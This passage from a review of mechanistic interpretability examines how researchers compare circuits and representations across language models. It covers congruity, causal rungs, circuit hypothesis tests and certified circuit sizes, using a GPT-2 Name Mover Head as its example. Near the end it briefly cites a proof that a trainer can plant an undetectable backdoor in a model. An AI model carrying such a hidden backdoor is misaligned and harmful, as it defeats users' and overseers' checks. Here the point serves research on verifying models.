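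Results for other architectures vary widely. Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found that most features of a transformer had a similar feature in Mamba, a language model architecture that doesn't use attention. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which also studies Mamba, reports that only 5% of features transfer between architectures. These results can both be true, because finding a similar feature is easier than transferring one, but they show that a claim of universality conveys little unless it specifies what was tested.

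*What, Where, and How* argues against treating universality as a yes-or-no question. In its experiments on models that write code, the ranking of how much circuits share across programming languages was consistent across models, but the amount of sharing differed. These recent studies all used fairly small models, so whether the leading systems of 2026 share parts is still largely untested.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

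Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They reasoned that the same world gives rise to both images and captions, and that a model has to solve more tasks as it improves, so fewer representations work for all of them.

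Huh and colleagues measured similarity mainly by nearest neighbours. For each item, they listed the items closest to it in each of two models and calculated the fraction of items the lists shared. More capable vision models agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision models when compared on matching captions and images. The best agreement between language and vision models was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in lists of ten. This is far more than chance would give, so the models share something, but they left open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

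In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić challenged the trend, arguing that width and depth both inflate similarity scores. The random-activation formula shows how width does this. Depth has the same effect because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, they compared each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA disappeared, while agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

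The surviving claim, that models increasingly agree about which things are alike, is weaker than the original. It gives little support for assuming that similar components in different models play the same role, since two models can agree that a cat is more like a dog than a car and compute this with entirely different attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues found a higher share of universal neurons in the smaller GPT-2 model, which if anything suggests that agreement between neurons falls as models grow. They note that establishing a trend would require more large models trained from several seeds.

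### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Similarity scores would be more useful if researchers knew when a high score implies a shared algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) try to establish this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as an algorithmic account of a network, and an implementation as any network that fits the account. They consider two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations. A researcher can then compare interpretations through their sets of implementations, without writing the interpretations down.

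Their procedure for two models, $h_1$ and $h_2$, is:

1. Find components of each model that don't matter for the task.
2. Change those components in various ways to produce variants of each model, which should still follow the same algorithm.
3. Pick two variants of $h_1$ and one of $h_2$, and measure how well a linear map can translate the activations of one into those of another, in both directions.
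4. Score 1 if the first variant of $h_1$ is at least as close to the other variant of $h_1$ as to the variant of $h_2$, and 0 otherwise.
5. Do the same with the roles of the models exchanged, repeat everything $n$ times, and add up the scores to get $s$.

The final measure, which they call congruity, is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the two models share an interpretation, a variant of one should be no closer to its sibling than to a variant of the other. Siblings are then closer in about half of the comparisons, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If siblings are always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. For example, if siblings are closer in 190 of 200 comparisons over 100 rounds, $s/n$ is 1.9 and congruity is 0.1.

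Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the distance between representations, $d_{\text{repr}}$, with the distance between interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$. The second distance is the furthest one might have to go from an implementation of either interpretation to reach the nearest implementation of the other. Slightly simplified, the bounds are

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-e}{L+1}\;\le\; d_{\text{interp}}\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+e+2\omega$$

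The term $e$ covers how much the models' outputs differ and how far each layer's activations are from being linearly related to the output. $L$ measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the representations, and $\omega$ is what the representations leave out about the circuit. Each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

The lower bound means that very different representations imply different interpretations, as long as the outputs are similar and $L$ is small. The upper bound is less helpful when an interpretation is abstract. If $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are both 3, the bound is at least 6 even when the representations match perfectly. So similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only when the interpretations are detailed enough that their implementations can't differ much.

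The procedure did well when Sun and Toneva tested it on transformers trained to implement known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and trained 100 transformers of various sizes to implement each one. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour alone would hardly have separated them. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different algorithms that start by sorting the numbers, and 0.01 between sorting algorithms and algorithms that look for duplicates.

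They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier evidence that the families use somewhat different circuits. The same pattern could also appear if models from one family have similar activations for reasons unrelated to this task, such as their training data. The experiment with 600 transformers avoids this problem because networks with the same algorithm varied greatly in architecture. A good control for the language models would be a task that both families solve in the same way. If congruity between the families stayed low on that task, the procedure would be detecting the family and not the algorithm.

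Two models can also be congruent at one level of detail and not at another. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level depends on which changes a researcher makes to produce the variants. A high score also doesn't show what the shared algorithm is. Its main use would be to let researchers study a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists have long inferred functions from familiar components. Suppose earlier studies found that a brain region is active when people feel fear, and a new study finds it active while people read political slogans. Concluding that the slogans frighten people is a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process. This inference is difficult to justify because most regions take part in many processes. Russell Poldrack analysed the practice in 2006, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among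 the problems that forced neuroscientists to reconsider their methods.

By Bayes' rule, activity in a region that is active in most tasks is weak evidence for any one of them. Poldrack's example was Broca's area, which many people associate with language. In a database of imaging results, it was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of the others. If the prior probability that a task involves language is 50%, activity in the area raises it only to 69%.

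The same holds for attention heads. Suppose a tenth of all prompts require copying a name, and a head is active on 90% of those prompts and 30% of the others. When the head is active, the probability that the model is copying a name is 25%. Researchers seldom know how often a head is active on the other prompts. Tigges and colleagues note that nobody has yet described what name-mover heads do across ordinary text.

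Circuits are often not specific enough to support the inference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are much more consistent across examples of a task than circuits made of neurons, but less specific to the task. If a head appears in the circuits for many tasks, finding it in two circuits is weak evidence that they have similar functions, just as activity in a brain region that is always active is weak evidence of a particular mental process.

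A correct description of an attention head's operation may not determine whether the head helps or hurts on a task. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already inclined to predict. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the correct name on the indirect-object task, which makes the model's answer worse. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they improve the answer by lowering the logit of the wrong name, because both names already have high logits when the signal reaches these heads, and the heads mostly suppress the repeated one. Describing the heads as lowering names the model is about to repeat would therefore be correct for both models, whereas calling them harmful to this task would be correct only for GPT-2 small.

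Successor heads carry a similar risk. Gould and colleagues found that these heads matter for continuing sequences in ordinary text, such as numbered lists, but also perform other tasks. A successor head that is active on a sentence about Monday may therefore be doing something unrelated to predicting Tuesday.

Resemblance between components becomes evidence of function when the known component's role predicts the result of an intervention in the new model. Tigges and colleagues assigned a head a role in the indirect-object circuit only if it scored above 10% on a test of the operation, such as copying, and disturbing it reduced the model's preference for the right name. For S-Inhibition Heads, they also removed the signal about the repeated name's position while keeping the signal about which name it was. This had to make the Name Mover Heads attend less to the right name and more to the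 repeated one, as it does in GPT-2 small.

The most informative prompts are those on which the borrowed role and its closest rival predict different results. A head in Pythia that lowers the logit of "John" might be suppressing either the name the model is most likely to repeat or the subject of the sentence. Both explanations predict the same result on the usual sentence about the drink. To distinguish them, a researcher could add earlier sentences that mention Mary several times, check that the model now favours "Mary" before the signal reaches the head, and then ablate the head. The logit of "Mary" should rise if it is a copy-suppression head, and the logit of "John" should rise if it suppresses subjects.

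## What evidence is enough to attribute a function

Several research groups have proposed standards for attributing a function to a component. These standards are easiest to compare when applied to a single claim, such as the claim that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the name. This head is one of Wang and colleagues' Name Mover Heads, so the claim has more support than most claims about components.

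### The causal ladder

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think researchers should match each claim about a network to the rung that their evidence reaches. For the head, the rungs are:

1. Association: in ordinary runs, does the head's activation go together with the model's answer?
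2. Intervention: does changing the head's activation change the answer, on average over some set of prompts?
3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, would the answer have been different if the head's activation had been different?

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. A probe that reads the recipient's name from the head's output provides evidence only for the first rung. Joshi and colleagues use the example of head 6 in layer 9, another Name Mover Head. After "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", the model should answer "John". If patching in the head's activation from a prompt with the names swapped moves the answer towards "Mary", a researcher may say that intervening on this head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the result holds for all prompts of this kind.

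In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as being on a higher rung than the evidence reached, often because they used verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". The researchers decided which rung each verb implies, and some writers may use "encodes" only out of habit, so the result is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

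Joshi and colleagues are strictest about the third rung, counterfactual claims. They hold that most such claims in interpretability are really interventional, because a counterfactual requires a model of everything that stays fixed while one thing changes. This seems too strict for claims about activations. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with only the head's activation changed, and because the weights are fixed and the computation is deterministic, the rerun appears to answer the counterfactual question for that prompt. The difficulty remains for claims about concepts. To say what the model would have answered if it had taken Mary to be the giver, we would need to know which activations would have changed together. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

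No rung of the ladder establishes what a head does, either. Patching the head could change the answer from "John" to "Mary" because the head copies the name it attends to, or because it lowers the logit of the other name. Both descriptions are causal, and a researcher could reach the third rung on every prompt without learning which is right. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

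### From a decodable name to a copied one

Hu and colleagues propose a set of principles that addresses this gap. They first note that every inference depends on how one measures, and then separate five questions, which they expect researchers to revisit rather than answer once in order. The table applies the questions to the head.

| Question | Test for the head | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
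| Is the head the right unit? | Check whether the copying belongs to this head, to part of it or to a group | Ablating all three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss |
| Does the model use the name in its output? | Change the name there and watch the prediction | Path patching from the head to the logits changes the answer |
| What operation does it perform? | Predict which logits will move and which won't | When a Name Mover Head attends to a name, that name is almost always among the five tokens it promotes most |
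| How does it depend on other parts? | Disturb the S-Inhibition Heads | Its attention shifts towards "John" |
| What stays the same elsewhere? | Repeat the tests on other texts and models | Pythia models also have name movers, but nobody has described what such heads do across ordinary text |

The evidence about the head is strong on the three middle questions and weaker on the other two. Hu and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method examines. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, task variables can still be decoded from the population of neurons when the neurons that respond selectively to them are left out. Someone who recorded only selective neurons would have missed this. If a loose group of heads that can substitute for one another copies names in GPT-2 small, then "this head copies the name" is true but describes only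 one member of the group.

Neuroscientists also have to ask whether the information they can decode is used. They can decode the category of object a person is looking at from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise the object. Testing whether a result is reproducible can also change which unit we choose to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders in which single features differed between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible, so in that case the subspace is a better unit than the feature.

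The principles require a description of the head to make predictions that rival descriptions don't share. For instance, a researcher could leave the head's attention unchanged but replace the value it reads at "Mary" with the value for "Paul". If the head copies, it should now directly raise "Paul" instead of "Mary". If it works by lowering "John", the change should make little difference. Wang and colleagues' weight calculation is close to this experiment, so it is stronger evidence of copying than any of their ablations.

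But Hu and colleagues give no thresholds, so two researchers could follow all five principles and still disagree about whether the head's effect is large enough, or whether three models are enough to call a mechanism stable.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Statistical tests make some of these decisions explicit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues start from three properties an ideal circuit should have. It preserves the model's performance, the model can't do the task without it, and it has no redundant edges. They turn each property into a strict test:

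- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. With the tolerance they used, the circuit must win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: once the circuit has been knocked out, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate what an irrelevant edge does, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges, many times over. A real edge has to beat 90% of these.

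They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two of the circuits are in transformers that the compiler Tracr built from known programs. Conmy and colleagues had already used these transformers to test ACDC.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of a given token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
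| Docstring (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the circuits that people found in trained networks passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. But the equivalence test is a poor measure of how closely a circuit approximates the model, because it counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's and ignores by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail, although it would be an excellent approximation for most purposes. A circuit that was 3 too high on half the inputs and 3 too low on the rest would pass.

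Passing an equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test detected no significant departure from the ideal, and a test is less likely to detect one with little data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests would miss a real failure.

Shi and colleagues' looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers could still remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and about a fifth of the edges of the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness went up and down as they removed more edges, which they attribute to complications such as the negative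 heads.

The knockout results depended on the method of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, knocking out the entire model did less damage on the two GPT-2 tasks than knocking out only the circuit. Knocking out the entire model this way gives the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, whereas knocking out only the circuit leaves a mixture of activations from two prompts, which doesn't occur when the model runs normally. The pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero. They concluded that knockouts alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

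Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders similarly found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly minor choices about how to ablate the rest of the model can change a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. They explain that the ablation partly defines the task. If the replacement activations come from sentences with the same places and objects, the circuit only has to choose a name, but if they come from unrelated text, it also has to work out that the answer is a name. A score such as Wang and colleagues' 87% therefore describes a circuit together with an ablation, and two scores are comparable only if researchers obtained them in the same way.

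For head 9, only the minimality test is directly relevant. Cutting the edge from the head to the output should do more damage than cutting edges on random paths, and it almost certainly would, since the head was among the three that raised the logit difference most. But the result would be the same if the head raised the logit for "Mary" by some operation other than copying. These tests measure whether a researcher has listed the right edges, which is possible even if every role the researcher assigned to them is wrong.

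### Networks with planted mechanisms

The two Tracr circuits show that the strict tests can be passed. If they couldn't, the failures in GPT-2 small would mean little. Networks with known mechanisms can also expose problems in a method. For example, ACDC recovered the two Tracr circuits with only one kind of ablation.

Compiled networks, however, have much tidier weights than networks trained by gradient descent, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained model. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with InterpBench, a collection of small transformers. They trained each network to follow a chosen algorithm internally, and penalised it when components outside the intended circuit affected the output. The circuit is therefore still known, but the weights are more realistic than a compiler's because they come from training. One of the networks performs a version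 of the indirect-object task.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on common tasks, mostly in ordinary language models. Gradient-based scores and learned masks did best at locating circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at locating a variable inside a layer, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better at this than plain neurons. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so a good score there means a method finds small circuits with the right effects. Other circuits might have the same effects.

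Planted mechanisms would be especially useful for testing claims about roles. Before relying on a test for copying, a researcher could train some networks in which a head copies the name and others in which a head reaches the same answer by suppressing the alternative. If the test gives the same result on both kinds, it can't support the claim about head 9. A test that distinguishes them could still be wrong about GPT-2 small, which might use a third operation that the researcher didn't plant.

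### The price of a claim

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how many experiments a claim about a mechanism requires. They define a certificate as a rule for deciding when to stop experimenting and assert the claim. The probability that following the rule leads to a false claim must be at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is.

The answer depends on how easily one could mistake the true mechanism for one that makes the claim false. Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism and $\theta'$ any mechanism for which the claim is false. Each possible experiment $a$ gives results with probabilities $P^a_\theta$ under the first and $P^a_{\theta'}$ under the second, and the researcher spends a share $w_a$ of the trials on it. The information distance is

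$$D^*=\max_{w}\ \min_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

This is the average evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials as well as possible. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that no single alternative need reach.) If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs on average at least

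$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha=0.05$ and a distance of 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the minimum is 3.0/0.1, or about 30.

A simple case shows where such a number comes from. Suppose the claim is that swapping a head's activation changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time, and in fact it always does. If the rate were only 90%, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%, so after 29 successes a researcher can assert the claim with an error probability below 5%. The distance here is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats. The cost rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold:

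| True success rate | Distance from 90% (nats) | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.105 | about 29 |
| 99% | 0.071 | about 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | about 180 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |

When the gap to the threshold is small, halving it roughly quadruples the evidence needed. In He and colleagues' experiments on circuits, the certificates needed 3.5 to 19 times as much evidence as the theoretical minimum.

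One study used the theory to measure circuit size, defined as the smallest number of components that carry the answer. It tested components with an interchange intervention, which swaps activations between two prompts. On the indirect-object task, the prompts differ only in the repeated name, and only the chosen heads' outputs at the last word are swapped. A set of heads is sufficient if the intervention's success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

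Networks with the same accuracy often had circuits of different sizes. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the sequence so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right, but at a threshold of 90% the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the indirect-object task, but GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and the others needed two each.

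The number of heads a model needs depends on the threshold. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five models needed three heads and others still needed two. In one model, the number went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, although accuracy barely changed. A difference of one head may therefore mean only that the best pair succeeds 94% of the time in one model and 96% in another. That is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in algorithm, such as the one between Clock and Pizza networks.

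He and colleagues then tested seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. Before each test they registered the claim, the sets of heads that might support it and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most $k$ heads is sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The actual number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, more often than the 80% they had aimed for.

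Showing that some set of a given number of heads is sufficient is relatively easy because one such set is enough. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. When both can be shown, they establish the circuit's exact size. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly, and the circuit had exactly two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters but exactly three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion.

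The usual practice is to try many sets on the same prompts and report the best result. Some sets do well by luck, and the best result is more likely to come from one of these. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

Certifying a circuit's size reveals very little about what its heads do. The three heads in GPT-2 small don't replace Wang and colleagues' 26, because the rest of the model keeps running and the three heads receive everything that earlier heads have computed. They also don't have to be heads that copy names. The S-Inhibition Heads only steer the attention of other heads, but they might well pass an interchange test because changing their signals can reverse the model's preference. A researcher could therefore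 have 95% confidence that a set of heads carries the answer without knowing whether any of them copies a name.

In principle, the theory also covers claims about roles. The claim that head 9 raises whatever name it attends to in more than 90% of cases is precise enough to certify, and the table above gives the minimum needed to do so. Certificates don't help with the hard part, which is choosing a measurable quantity that is high only if the head copies.

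### Putting behaviour first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that researchers should start inside the network. They criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions in language models by looking for internal states with the right properties, because they think the results are too fragile without a study of how the whole system behaves in many contexts.

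For example, philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose, as a lawyer might accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Belief changes with the evidence, while acceptance also changes with what is at stake. A probe that detects whether a model treats a sentence as true would probably respond to both. Separating belief from acceptance requires varying the evidence and the stakes and observing what the system does. One probe for truth worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones.

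Their argument borrows from a similar debate in neuroscience. Some electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and researchers had studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals usually come from other fish, while prey disturb only a small part of the field. They then applied signals to a small part of the field and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Studying the neurons more closely would not have revealed this mechanism without the change in input.

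Friedman and Duede direct this objection at attributions of mental states, and they accept that mechanistic research is worth pursuing. The objection has less force against "copies the name", which is a much simpler attribution than "believes". But it does apply to the choice of test sentences. For example, the backup heads got their misleading name because of the templates Wang and colleagues used.

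The objection is wrong if it means that behaviour could replace internal evidence. He and colleagues constructed two networks, one with feedback among its units and one a simple chain, whose output probabilities are exactly the same two steps after any input. For any experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that moment, $D^*$ is zero, so even a million trials would not distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The two networks match only at that delay, so reading the output at other times might distinguish them, but He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has such a counterpart for any chosen delay.

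Twins like these can be built deliberately. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it such that nobody who can only query the model could feasibly find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. Testing in more varied contexts would not solve that problem.

Friedman and Duede's most useful suggestion for claims about components may be their standard for a good behavioural test, which they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. This standard applies equally well to experiments inside a network. Patching head 9 from a prompt with the names swapped is not a severe test of copying, because a head that only lowered the score for "John" could also pass. A more severe test is to replace the value the head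 reads at one name with the value for another. Doing this in news reports, recipes and dialogue, wherever the head attends strongly to a name, would also answer most of the worry about templates.
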